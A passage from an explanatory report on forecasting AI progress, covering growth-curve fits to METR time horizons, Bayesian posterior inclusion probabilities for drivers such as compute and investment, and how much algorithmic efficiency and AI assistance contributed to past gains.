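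In the product model, technologies multiply one another, so the growth rate of the total is the sum of their separate growth rates. If each technology follows an S-curve, its growth rate falls towards zero as it matures, and steady exponential growth requires a supply of new technologies. In the version where both base ability and reasoning follow S-curves, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

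Later results contradict both forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 12 hours. On METR's private tasks alone, its horizon was about 7 hours, well above the S-curve's apparent ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, which may explain part of the gap, but horizons on the new tasks also rose, from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The product model fails less obviously. An exponential through o3 that doubles every seven months reaches about eight hours in July 2026, and a reasoning term already past its inflection point could at most double that, to about 16 hours. Faisal reported a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than twice as long.

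Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* listed Ge and colleagues' S-curve first among plateaus that forecasters had announced too early, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power was about to stop growing. That criticism is fair to the curve but too harsh on the paper, because Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Growth also outpaced the exponential they were arguing against. At a doubling every seven months, o3's 110-minute time horizon would have grown to about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured.

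The same essay offers a rule for when a plateau is likely if nothing else is known, which is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. AI has improved quickly since about 2019, so the median is another seven years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is

2 / (7 + 2) = 22%

The answer depends on what counts as the trend. If the pace changed in 2024, the current trend is about two years old, and the same formula gives a 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%, chance of another change in pace, which could be a further acceleration. The rule is still a useful reminder that one failed early forecast of a slowdown doesn't justify giving a slowdown a prior probability close to zero.

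### What a short series can separate

The failed S-curve had its ceiling in the wrong place, but one with a much higher ceiling would fit the same data. Below its ceiling, an S-curve is related to the exponential it started on by

h = exponential × (1 − h/γ)

At 10% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential, and the gap reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point. In its March note, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. A single reading therefore can't reveal a ceiling much before growth has begun to slow. More readings reduce the uncertainty, except for errors they all share.

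Epidemiologists have the same difficulty early in an outbreak. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) compares an exponential curve with two more flexible ones, including one with a ceiling, and studies how much more precisely the parameters can be estimated as case numbers grow. AI forecasters could do the same with simulated data. They would choose a ceiling, generate horizons with realistic errors, and see how many releases it takes before the fitted curve recovers the ceiling.

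One surprisingly high result can rule out a low ceiling but provides little evidence about acceleration. Suppose 13 systems appear at two-month intervals on a trend that doubles every four months. If the last one scores twice as high as expected, the fitted doubling time falls only to about 3.8 months. Todd made this point about Claude Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The previous release on METR's chart, Opus 4.6, was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%.

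It is even harder to tell apart different kinds of superexponential growth. Suppose a capability A grows according to

dA/dt = k × A^(1+ε)

If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is even slightly positive, A becomes infinite after a time equal to the current doubling time divided by 0.69ε. With a current doubling time of 4.3 months, that is about 10 years if ε is 0.05 and each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before, or about 5 years if ε is 0.1 and each takes 7% less. No existing series of time horizons is precise enough to distinguish these values of ε from each other or from zero.

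*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar argument about feedback from AI to AI research. Once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, growth becomes infinite only if that time shrinks to zero fast enough. Growth that accelerates but stays finite therefore looks much more likely. The paper also argues that time horizons are a poor measure for settling the question, because they could become infinite while other capabilities don't.

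Newer data haven't settled the choice between a straight line and a gentle curve. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, just below Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the straight line. The difference might reflect acceleration or METR's change of tasks. Between METR's previous two task suites, one doubling on the older tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the newer ones. Another change of that size would shorten a measured doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.6 without any acceleration.

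Moss's forecasts suggest when there might be enough data to tell the quadratic from the straight line. The quadratic reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, ten months before the straight line does. The straight line is then 2.3 doublings lower, a factor of five, which is more than METR's typical error. To measure that difference, METR would need enough tasks that take people weeks, and human completion times for them that are more than guesses.

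## Selecting drivers with posterior inclusion probabilities

A growth curve fitted against the date can't show which inputs caused the growth. To decide which of compute, data, algorithmic efficiency and investment belong in a structural model, a forecaster can fit a model for each combination of these drivers and see which models the data support. A driver's posterior inclusion probability, or PIP, is the total posterior probability of the models that contain it.

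Growth economists have used PIPs for more than twenty years to study why incomes rise faster in some countries than in others. A brief search of preprints found no PIP analysis of the drivers of AI progress, though one may exist elsewhere. The method's record in growth economics is therefore the best available guide to how it would perform on AI data.

### From models to inclusion probabilities

The calculation has five steps:

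1. List the candidate drivers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors behind past progress, and a forecaster might add investment.
2. Form every subset of the list, including the empty one. Each subset is a model, so four drivers give 16 models and ten give 1,024.
3. Choose a prior probability for each subset and a prior distribution for the coefficients in each model.
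4. Calculate each model's posterior probability from its prior probability and marginal likelihood, as in BMA.
5. For each driver, add up the posterior probabilities of the models that contain it.

For linear regressions, Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, replace the marginal likelihood with an approximation equivalent to BIC:

p(M_j | y) ∝ p(M_j) × n^(−k_j/2) × SSE_j^(−n/2)

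Here n is the number of observations, k_j is the number of drivers in model j, and SSE_j is the model's sum of squared errors. With 36 AI systems, each extra driver divides a model's score by √36, or 6, so it has to reduce the SSE by about 9.5% to offset this penalty.

Suppose a forecaster has capability scores for 36 systems and two candidate drivers, compute and investment. Each driver has a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, independent of the other, so each of the four possible models has a prior probability of 0.25. After the data are taken into account, the model with neither driver has a probability of almost zero, compute only has 0.45, investment only has 0.40 and the model with both has 0.15. The posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of compute is therefore 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and the PIP of investment is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

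At least one of the two drivers is practically certain to belong, but the data can't determine which. Someone who saw only those two PIPs might instead think there was a fair chance that neither driver mattered. That chance would be 0.40 × 0.45, or 18%, if the two were independent.

The joint inclusion probability, which is the probability that both drivers belong in the model, is 0.15, less than half the 0.33 that independence would imply. Investment has only a 25% probability (0.15/0.60) of belonging if compute is in the model, but is practically certain to belong if compute is not. The drivers are therefore substitutes. A forecaster should report joint probabilities alongside PIPs whenever drivers are strongly correlated.

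### How many drivers to expect

If each of K drivers has the same prior inclusion probability θ, the prior for a model with k drivers is

p(M_j) = θ^k × (1 − θ)^(K − k)

Lowering θ favors smaller models. At θ = 0.2, each one-driver model has a prior of 0.16, while the model with both drivers has a prior of 0.04. The table compares three values of θ on the same data.

| | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
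|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Investment only | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| PIP of compute | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| PIP of investment | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

A PIP means little without the prior inclusion probability, θ. When θ is 0.2, the data raise investment's probability of inclusion from 0.20 to 0.49, which is evidence for including it even though the PIP is below one half. When θ is 0.8, the PIP is much higher, at 0.69, but the data have lowered it from 0.80.

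A θ of 0.5 gives every model the same prior probability, which favors large models when the list of candidates is long. With 67 candidate variables, it puts over 99% of the prior probability on models with at least 25 of them. *Determinants of economic growth* (Bruns and Ioannidis, 2020) instead gives θ a beta distribution, so that the data can influence the typical model size. In the two-driver example, treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives PIPs of 0.65 and 0.61.

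### Near-copies and groups of drivers

Suppose the forecaster adds a second estimate of compute that is almost perfectly correlated with the first. There are now eight models. The two estimates fit equally well, and using both fits no better than using one but incurs the sixfold penalty. With θ at 0.5, the PIP of the original compute estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.41, and the second estimate also has a PIP of 0.41. Investment's PIP falls from 0.55 to 0.43 but is now the highest.

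Yet the probability that at least one compute estimate belongs in the model rose from 0.60 to 0.76. The copy gave compute an extra chance of inclusion, which raised the prior probability of including compute in some form from 0.50 to 0.75. The individual PIPs therefore understate the support for compute, while the group's PIP overstates it.

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues recognized this difficulty but gave their variables independent priors anyway. They noted that a researcher who had already included a country's number of revolutions would probably think its number of assassinations less likely to belong in the model.

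One remedy is to set priors for groups first. Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, test a version in which each group of related variables has the same prior probability of being represented. Within a group, subsets of strongly correlated variables get less of the prior than subsets of weakly correlated ones. Economists call this a dilution prior. The version they use is proportional to the determinant of the variables' correlation matrix, which for two variables with correlation r is

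1 − r²

This is 0.75 if r is 0.5 and 0.02 if r is 0.99. In the example, the two compute estimates form one group with a prior of 0.5, and investment forms another.

| | One compute estimate | With the near-copy | With the near-copy and a dilution prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP of first compute estimate | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| PIP of second compute estimate | – | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| PIP of investment | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
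| At least one compute estimate | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The dilution prior returns the inclusion probability for compute as a group to its original value. The separate PIPs of 0.30 reflect only the choice between two versions of the same number.

The same correction is not appropriate for every pair of correlated drivers. If compute and investment had a correlation of 0.95 and the forecaster put them in one group, the probability that both belong in the model would fall from 0.15 to below 0.02. That drop is reasonable if the two drivers measure the same thing, but not if they are separate causes that happened to grow together. Correlations can't distinguish these cases, so the forecaster has to decide which drivers measure the same thing before looking at the results.

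Some AI drivers are related by definition. On a logarithmic scale, compute is the sum of spending and compute per dollar, so any two of the three fit the data equally well. If spending and compute per dollar matter only through compute, then compute alone fits just as well and avoids the penalty for a second driver. The candidate list should contain either compute or its two components.

Algorithmic efficiency raises a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it affects capability only through its product with training compute. The two then form a single driver, effective compute, so separate PIPs for them make little sense. To test the assumption, they call for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales of compute. These estimates also can't be derived from the capability scores in the regression, or the same results would appear on both sides of the equation.

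### How the coefficient prior concentrates the result

PIPs also depend on how large the forecaster expects the coefficients to be. Steel warns that this sensitivity doesn't vanish as the sample grows. Many economists use a g-prior, a normal distribution centered on zero whose variance is proportional to a number g. When g is large, the prior allows large coefficients and hardly pulls the estimates towards zero. For two models with the same number of drivers and the same prior probability, the odds in favor of model 1 are

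odds = [(1 + g × (1 − R₂²)) / (1 + g × (1 − R₁²))]^((n − 1)/2)

where R² is the share of variation that a model explains. Suppose compute alone explains 91% of the variation among 43 systems and investment alone explains 90%. If g is 10, the odds in favor of compute are about 3 to 1. They rise to 6 to 1 if g is 43, and to 9 to 1 if g is extremely large. The data and the fitted lines are practically the same each time, but a one-point difference in fit counts for more.

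A larger g also penalizes each extra driver more heavily, by a factor of √(1 + g). This factor is about 3 when g is 10 and about 7 when g is 43. A common benchmark sets g to the larger of n and K², which is 4,489 for 67 variables and makes the factor 67. With a large g, a few best-fitting models can therefore receive nearly all the probability, which Feldkircher and Zeugner called the supermodel effect.

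A hyper-g prior gives g its own distribution, so the data can determine how much to shrink the coefficients. When the data are noisy, g tends to be smaller and the probability spreads over more models. The prior may help less with AI data, because inputs that rise steadily fit rising capability scores very well. With an R² of 0.90 from 43 systems, the value of g that best fits the data is about 370. At that value, the odds in favor of compute are still almost 9 to 1.

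### What happened when economists revised their data

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues had 67 candidate explanations for the economic growth of 88 countries between 1960 and 1996. When they put all 67 in one regression, only one was statistically significant at the 10% level. There were about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible models, so they estimated posterior inclusion probabilities from a random sample of 89 million. They expected a good model to contain about seven variables, which gave each candidate a prior inclusion probability of 7/67, or about 0.10.

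The data raised the posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of 18 variables above their priors. Location in East Asia had the highest PIP, at 0.82, followed by primary schooling in 1960 at 0.80 and the price of investment goods at 0.77. The researchers then varied the expected model size from 5 to 28 variables, and 13 of the 18 stayed above their priors in the larger models. The PIP for mining's share of the economy rose from 0.07 to 0.76, mostly because of Botswana, which discovered diamonds and grew exceptionally fast. A single unusual AI system could raise a driver's PIP in the same way.

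Ciccone and Jarociński repeated the analysis with later versions of the Penn World Table, the source of the income data. They used the same explanatory variables but got very different results.

| Variable | PIP, version 6.0 | PIP, version 6.1 | PIP, version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in 1960 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Primary schooling in 1960 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Price of investment goods | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
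| Share of land in the tropics | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Fertility in the 1960s | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Ten variables had a PIP above one half in version 6.1, version 6.2 or both. Eight of them were above one half in only one version, and each of those eight PIPs differed by more than 40 percentage points between the versions. Yet the growth rates in the two versions had a correlation of 93.5%.

Small data revisions can change PIPs a lot because the formula for posterior probability raises each model's sum of squared errors to a large negative power, which is −44 with 88 countries. If a revision lowers that sum by just 1.5% for every model containing some variable, the variable's PIP almost doubles relative to the others. These changes don't necessarily cancel out across models, because a few best-fitting models largely determine each PIP. When Ciccone and Jarociński considered only models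 with one variable, the best variable explained 33% of the variation and had a PIP of 84%, while the sixth best explained 25% and had a PIP of 0.6%.

They also created 30 artificial data sets by adding small random errors to version 6.1. The artificial growth rates had a correlation of about 98% with the originals. Even so, of the seven variables with PIPs above one half, an average of two had PIPs that changed by more than 40 points. Grouping didn't solve the problem either. Under the dilution prior, the PIP for a group of population-growth variables was 0.24, 0.50 and 0.94 in the three versions.

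Part of the instability arose because they used as many countries as each version of the data allowed, so the sample shrank from 88 to 84 and then 79. Feldkircher and Zeugner replied in *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants* that comparing the same countries and using the hyper-g prior each make the results more stable. Rockey and Temple (2015) reduced the instability by including initial income and regional indicators in every model, so that the other variables were assessed only on how well they explained the remaining variation.

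These replies made the PIPs more stable but less informative. According to Bruns and Ioannidis, the PIPs in both replies were spread so evenly that it was hard to say that any variable was more important than the rest, a result they call "robust ambiguity". This only partly vindicates the method, since much of the original ranking depended on treating small differences in fit as strong evidence.

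Doppelhofer, Moe Hansen and Weeks (2017) later reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Determinants of long-term economic growth redux*. They combined eight versions of the Penn World Table, treated each country's true income as unknown, and estimated the size of the measurement errors together with the growth model. They identified 18 variables related to growth. Their main analysis used a fixed coefficient prior of the kind the replies had criticized, so it doesn't fully settle the dispute. But modeling the measurement errors is better than choosing one version of the data and treating it as exact.

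PIPs can also change with the period studied. Bruns and Ioannidis applied the more stable priors to 37 variables in 63 countries, using overlapping periods of 20 and 35 years between 1960 and 2010. PIPs were evenly spread across the variables in the early periods, but education and demography stood out in the recent ones. The researchers found signs that this shift reflected a real change in the causes of growth, not just noise or better data. An AI forecaster who pools systems from before and after the arrival of reasoning models assumes that each driver mattered equally in both periods.

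AI forecasters also have revisions to test, including METR's March 2026 correction and its changes of task suite. A PIP that stays high across these versions deserves more trust than one that is high in only one of them.

### Why a high PIP doesn't mean a large effect

A PIP measures how strongly the data support including a driver, not how much the driver matters. In the 2004 growth study, coastal population density had a PIP of 0.43 and life expectancy had a PIP of 0.21. But in models that included them, a one-standard-deviation increase in life expectancy was associated with about one extra percentage point of annual growth, twice as much as the same increase in coastal density. A driver with a large effect can have a lower PIP than one with a small effect if it hardly varies in the data, because its effect is then estimated less precisely.

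To get an effect that allows for the chance that the driver doesn't belong, the forecaster multiplies:

average coefficient = PIP × average coefficient in models that include the driver

Suppose compute has a PIP of 0.60, and doubling it adds 4 ECI points in the models that include it and none in the models that don't. The average effect is 2.4 points, but because the two groups of models differ, the forecaster should also report their predictions separately.

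A driver's effect may also depend on the other drivers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that compute and better algorithms complement each other, so past gains don't show what would happen if only one of them grew by many orders of magnitude. A high PIP for compute is therefore no reason to expect compute alone to sustain the past rate of progress.

### Why a PIP can't prove a cause

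A driver can have a high PIP without causing progress. Investment can improve capability, for example, but a successful model also attracts investment, which would make spending in the same year look like a better predictor than it is. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring most variables as near as possible to the start of the growth period. An AI forecaster could similarly use spending that companies committed before they knew how well the model performed.

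Shared trends are harder to handle, because almost anything that rose steadily alongside capability would appear to explain progress. One safeguard, similar to Rockey and Temple's, is to include the release date in every model. A driver then counts only to the extent that it explains why some systems are better or worse than others released at about the same time. This makes the test stricter but leaves much less variation to work with.

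Investment shows how a real cause can receive a low PIP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a chain in which hardware prices determine how much compute a budget buys, and algorithmic efficiency then determines how well the resulting model performs. If methods stay the same, the last step is simply

capability = a + b × ln(compute) + error

Once a model includes compute, investment explains no further variation in capability. Two developers who used the same compute and the same methods should get equally capable systems, even if one paid twice as much for its chips. With 36 systems and a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, investment has a PIP of about 0.14 if including it doesn't improve the fit. But investment still affects capability through compute. If hardware prices stay the same, doubling the budget doubles compute, which adds about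 4 ECI points at 13.3 points per tenfold increase.

Whether to leave out investment therefore depends on the purpose of the forecast. A forecaster who already knows how much compute the next system will use doesn't need to know what that compute will cost. But leaving out investment because of its low PIP would be a serious mistake when forecasting the effects of a fall in funding. In that case, investment belongs in a separate equation that predicts compute, as in *GATE*. Investment also pays for researchers, data and experiments, so it could still help explain progress after controlling for training compute.

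Similarly, in the growth study, investment as a share of GDP became insignificant and had the wrong sign once the candidate list included the price of investment goods. Investment may still matter for growth. Cheap machinery may raise growth by encouraging countries to buy more of it, and a regression that includes both the price and the amount can hide this effect.

### Too few systems with known compute

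A PIP analysis needs data on the same drivers and the same capability measure for every system. Among the 62 systems that Costa audited, all 35 open-weight systems had training-compute estimates, but only 8 of the 27 closed ones did. No closed system from 2026 had an estimate.

With four drivers there are 16 possible models, and the largest has five coefficients, counting the constant. Only seven systems also have a METR time horizon, which is too few to compare these models. A forecaster who used the ECI could include open-weight systems, but would have at most 43 systems even if every one had a score.

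The missing systems also aren't a random sample, because disclosure depends on the company, the release date and whether the company publishes the trained model. PIPs from the remaining systems would mostly reflect open-weight models and older closed ones, and might miss drivers that became important only recently at the frontier.

A simple calculation shows what more data could and couldn't achieve. Suppose capability depends only on compute, which explains 90% of the variation, and investment acts entirely through compute, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two. Investment alone then explains 0.90 × 0.99², or 88%. Comparing the two one-driver models with the approximate formula gives typical odds in favor of compute of

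(0.118 / 0.100)^(n/2)

The ratio is 1.8 to 1 with seven systems, which would leave the question open, and about 35 to 1 with 43, which would settle it fairly well if the compute figures were exact.

Compute estimates aren't exact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval spanning roughly a factor of five. Suppose every compute estimate has an independent error of that size and the true values have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Measured compute then explains 86% of the variation, less than the 88% that investment explains. If the forecaster knows investment exactly, the odds with 43 systems become about 34 to 1 in favor of investment, even though investment matters only through compute. Adding more systems with equally uncertain compute would make the wrong answer look more certain.

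Investment figures may be no more accurate. If someone estimated a training run's cost by multiplying its estimated compute by a chip price, the cost would contain the same error as the compute estimate and nearly duplicate it. Doppelhofer and colleagues' approach to national incomes would suit these data better. The forecaster would treat each system's true compute and spending as unknown, specify which errors the two estimates share, and estimate the true values together with the regression.

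## Estimating how much each driver contributes

A driver can belong in a forecasting model and still matter little, so forecasters also need to know how much progress each driver accounts for. Most research estimates how much came from compute and how much from algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding the date to a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and amount of training data.

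### A scaling law that includes the date

The scaling law they started from is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities, which grow every year even if the real ones stay the same:

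effective N = N × e^(at)

effective D = D × e^(bt)

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates at which better methods get more out of each parameter and each piece of text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate a + b. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every

ln 2 / (a + b) years

The researchers collected results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of test text, and 231 of them had all the information needed for the equation. They estimated that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year, close to the threefold gain that many forecasts assume.

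Ho and colleagues reached this number after comparing about 90 versions of the equation by leave-one-out cross-validation. In some versions, better methods reduced only the number of parameters needed or only the amount of data. Others had separate constants for each test set, or exponents that changed over time. The lowest mean squared error was 0.0485, but they preferred a version with an error of 0.0486 because it had two fewer parameters and gave a single rate of progress for all the test sets.

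Pooling the estimates from the ten best versions left the median almost unchanged at 7.8 months but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The table converts these halving times into yearly gains. It also shows the share of growth in effective compute that came from physical compute, measured on a logarithmic scale and assuming that physical compute doubled every six months.

| Halving time | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of growth due to physical compute |
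|---|---|---|
| 17.6 months (top of pooled interval) | 1.6× | 75% |
| 14.3 months (top of preferred interval) | 1.8× | 70% |
| 8.4 months (preferred version) | 2.7× | 58% |
| 4.5 months (bottom of preferred interval) | 6.3× | 43% |
| 1.5 months (bottom of pooled interval) | 256× | 20% |

Nobody believes the 256-fold figure, but even the preferred version leaves open whether compute or algorithms contributed more. There is also too little data to say much about whether the pace of progress changed. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but there was little difference when the researchers split the data at other years. When they left out every model built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative value would mean that methods were getting worse.

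### Dividing the credit

In this equation, the benefit of a better method depends on the size of the training run, so the coefficients alone don't show how much each driver contributed. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. A driver's Shapley value is the improvement from adding that driver, averaged over every possible order of adding the drivers one at a time.

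Suppose a developer moves from a small training run with old methods to a large run with new ones. The table gives the perplexity of each combination. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | 60 | 45 |
| Large run | 30 | 22.5 |

The total improvement is 37.5 points. If compute is counted first, it accounts for 30 of them and the new methods for 7.5. If the methods are counted first, they account for 15 and compute for 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributes 26.25 points, or 70% of the total, and the methods contribute 30%.

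These shares divide up past progress, but they don't predict what happens when one driver stops. Without the larger run, the developer in the example would have lost 60% of the improvement, and without the new methods it would have lost 20%. Neither number equals its driver's Shapley share, and the two don't add up to 100%. To estimate the effect of a compute slowdown, a forecaster should rerun the structural model with slower compute growth instead of multiplying past progress by a share.

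The shares also depend on the scale used to measure progress. If compute grows 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, compute accounts for two thirds of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute. The Shapley calculation attributes only about 55% of the growth in effective compute itself to compute. Ho and colleagues measured improvement in perplexity, without taking logarithms, and compared pairs of well-known models. The RNNs and LSTMs in the table are designs that came before the transformer.

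| From | To | Larger models | More training data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| RNN, 2012 | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 49% | 46% | 5% |

The estimated shares are 60% to 95% for compute and 5% to 40% for algorithms. These ranges show how the shares vary across pairs of models, all calculated from one fitted equation, and are not confidence intervals. The compute share also includes the contribution of more training data. A forecaster who treats data as a separate driver would have to subtract its share, which ranges from nothing to almost half.

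Algorithms account for a smaller share in the later pairs. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because spending on compute rose sharply, since they found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress. If so, the 5% share is weak evidence about the future. If compute growth slowed while methods kept improving, the share of algorithms would rise again even if the quality of research stayed the same.

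The study also estimated that adopting the transformer alone was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress from a single invention, so progress was much less even than a smooth yearly rate suggests.

### Developers who know how good their methods are

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can't be literally true, and that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The estimate may therefore overstate the contribution of scale and understate that of better methods, or the reverse.

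His argument is simplest when only data matter. Suppose that, among developers in the same year, one with 1% more data tends to have methods that are c% better. A regression that can't see the quality of the methods credits data with both effects, so it overstates the effect of data by a factor of 1 + c. Data also grow over time, at a yearly rate s, so the regression wrongly takes c × s away from the credit due to algorithmic progress. Rearranging Whitfill's result gives

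estimated rate = (true rate − c × s) / (1 + c)

If the true rate is 45% a year and data grow at 50% a year, the estimate is 29% when c is 0.2 and 69% when c is −0.2. More data from the same developers wouldn't remove the error.

Whitfill then ran simulations with the actual dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. He set the true rate at 45% and varied the correlation between the size of a developer's data set and the unseen quality of its methods.

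| Correlation | Estimated yearly rate | Implied doubling time of effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| None | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

He doesn't claim to know which row is right. The correlation could be positive, because organizations that are good at collecting data are often good at everything else, or negative, because a developer with better methods can lead the market without paying for a huge training run. He also warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much he let the quality of methods vary.

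One piece of evidence suggests a negative correlation. The exponent on data (β in the scaling law) is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, where this bias can't arise, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If their estimate is nine times too small, dividing by it would overstate algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

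By the formula above, selection seems to explain only part of the gap. To shrink the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, c would have to be about −0.89. Whitfill assumes in the simulations that Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly rate of about 90%. With that c, the true rate would be negative if training sets had grown by more than about 11% a year, which they almost certainly did. Methods surely didn't get worse, so something else must account for much of the difference. But a c much closer to zero could still make the estimate wrong by half.

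Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from published models, including posterior inclusion probabilities. The best remedy is to train models of several sizes with both old and new methods. If that isn't possible, a forecaster could look for events that changed a developer's compute but not its methods, such as a delayed delivery of chips.

### Why published rates disagree

Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's newer figure is about sixfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues give a range from threefold to tenfold. Part of the disagreement is statistical, since the interval around Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8.4 months extends down to 4.5 months, equivalent to slightly more than sixfold a year.

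The rest is partly due to different definitions of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out later fine-tuning and methods that improve answers by having the model reason step by step. The sixfold figure comes from scores on many benchmarks, so it includes improvements from those later stages. Forecasters predicting ECI scores or time horizons should use the broader definition.

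Estimates also differ in whose progress they measure. Catch-up estimates measure how much less compute a follower needs to reproduce an old result. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, and a year later a rival matches it with 10^24. The catch-up rate is tenfold a year. But the rival may have trained on text written by the leader's model, and the rival's total doesn't include the compute behind that text. The leader can't use this shortcut to build something better than any existing model, so its own methods may have improved only threefold. Catch-up rates are right for forecasting when smaller developers will reach a known capability, but they exaggerate how fast the frontier moves.

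Better data make the boundary even less clear. If a developer removes junk from its training text and reaches the same loss with half as much text, data efficiency doubles as measured by the scaling law. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't separate improvements in the data from improvements in how well the algorithm uses them. This may not matter for a forecast of the next year. It matters over a longer period because a single rate assumes that both sources of improvement last equally long, and developers could run out of good text to select or of ways to improve it while still inventing better algorithms.

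### Gains that depend on scale

A yearly rate also implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. On that assumption, Ho and colleagues calculate that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew a millionfold. They are wary of the 22,000-fold figure. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, although few early researchers had enough compute to train the large, inefficient models that such a comparison requires. They also write that their results aren't good evidence that a tiny modern model could match a much larger old one.

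The efficiency of some methods clearly depends on scale. Older designs such as LSTMs, for example, can be more efficient than transformers in small models. The researchers also estimate that DeepMind's improved 2022 rule for balancing model size against training data cuts the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four, depending on model size.

For example, suppose that an old method and a new one perform equally well at 10^18 operations. Above that level, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 under the old method and −0.06 under the new one. At 10^20 operations, the old method would need 2.5 times as much compute to match the new one, and at 10^25 it would need 25 times as much. A study that compared small models in one year with large models in another would report rapid algorithmic progress, even if no further methods had been invented since the new one.

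This matters most for forecasts of a compute slowdown. Algorithmic progress can in principle continue after compute stops growing if its gains are equal at every scale, but if they depend on scale, some of what looked like algorithmic progress stops too. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their equation in which the exponents varied. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. As with the growth curves fitted to METR's data, models that fit past results about equally well lead to different forecasts.

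### AI assistance as a driver

Until recently, human researchers did nearly all the work of improving the methods. Research-feedback models also include the contribution of AI systems, which became easier to estimate in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews.

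METR estimates that AI progress has been roughly twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause AI progress to speed up. Compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but it had also been growing before the speedup, so it can't explain the change. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI and describes that number as very uncertain.

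An 80% share of the acceleration is a much smaller share of total progress. If the pace rises from 1 to 2, AI use contributes 0.8, which is 40% of the new pace. The table applies the same 80% to the ends of METR's range.

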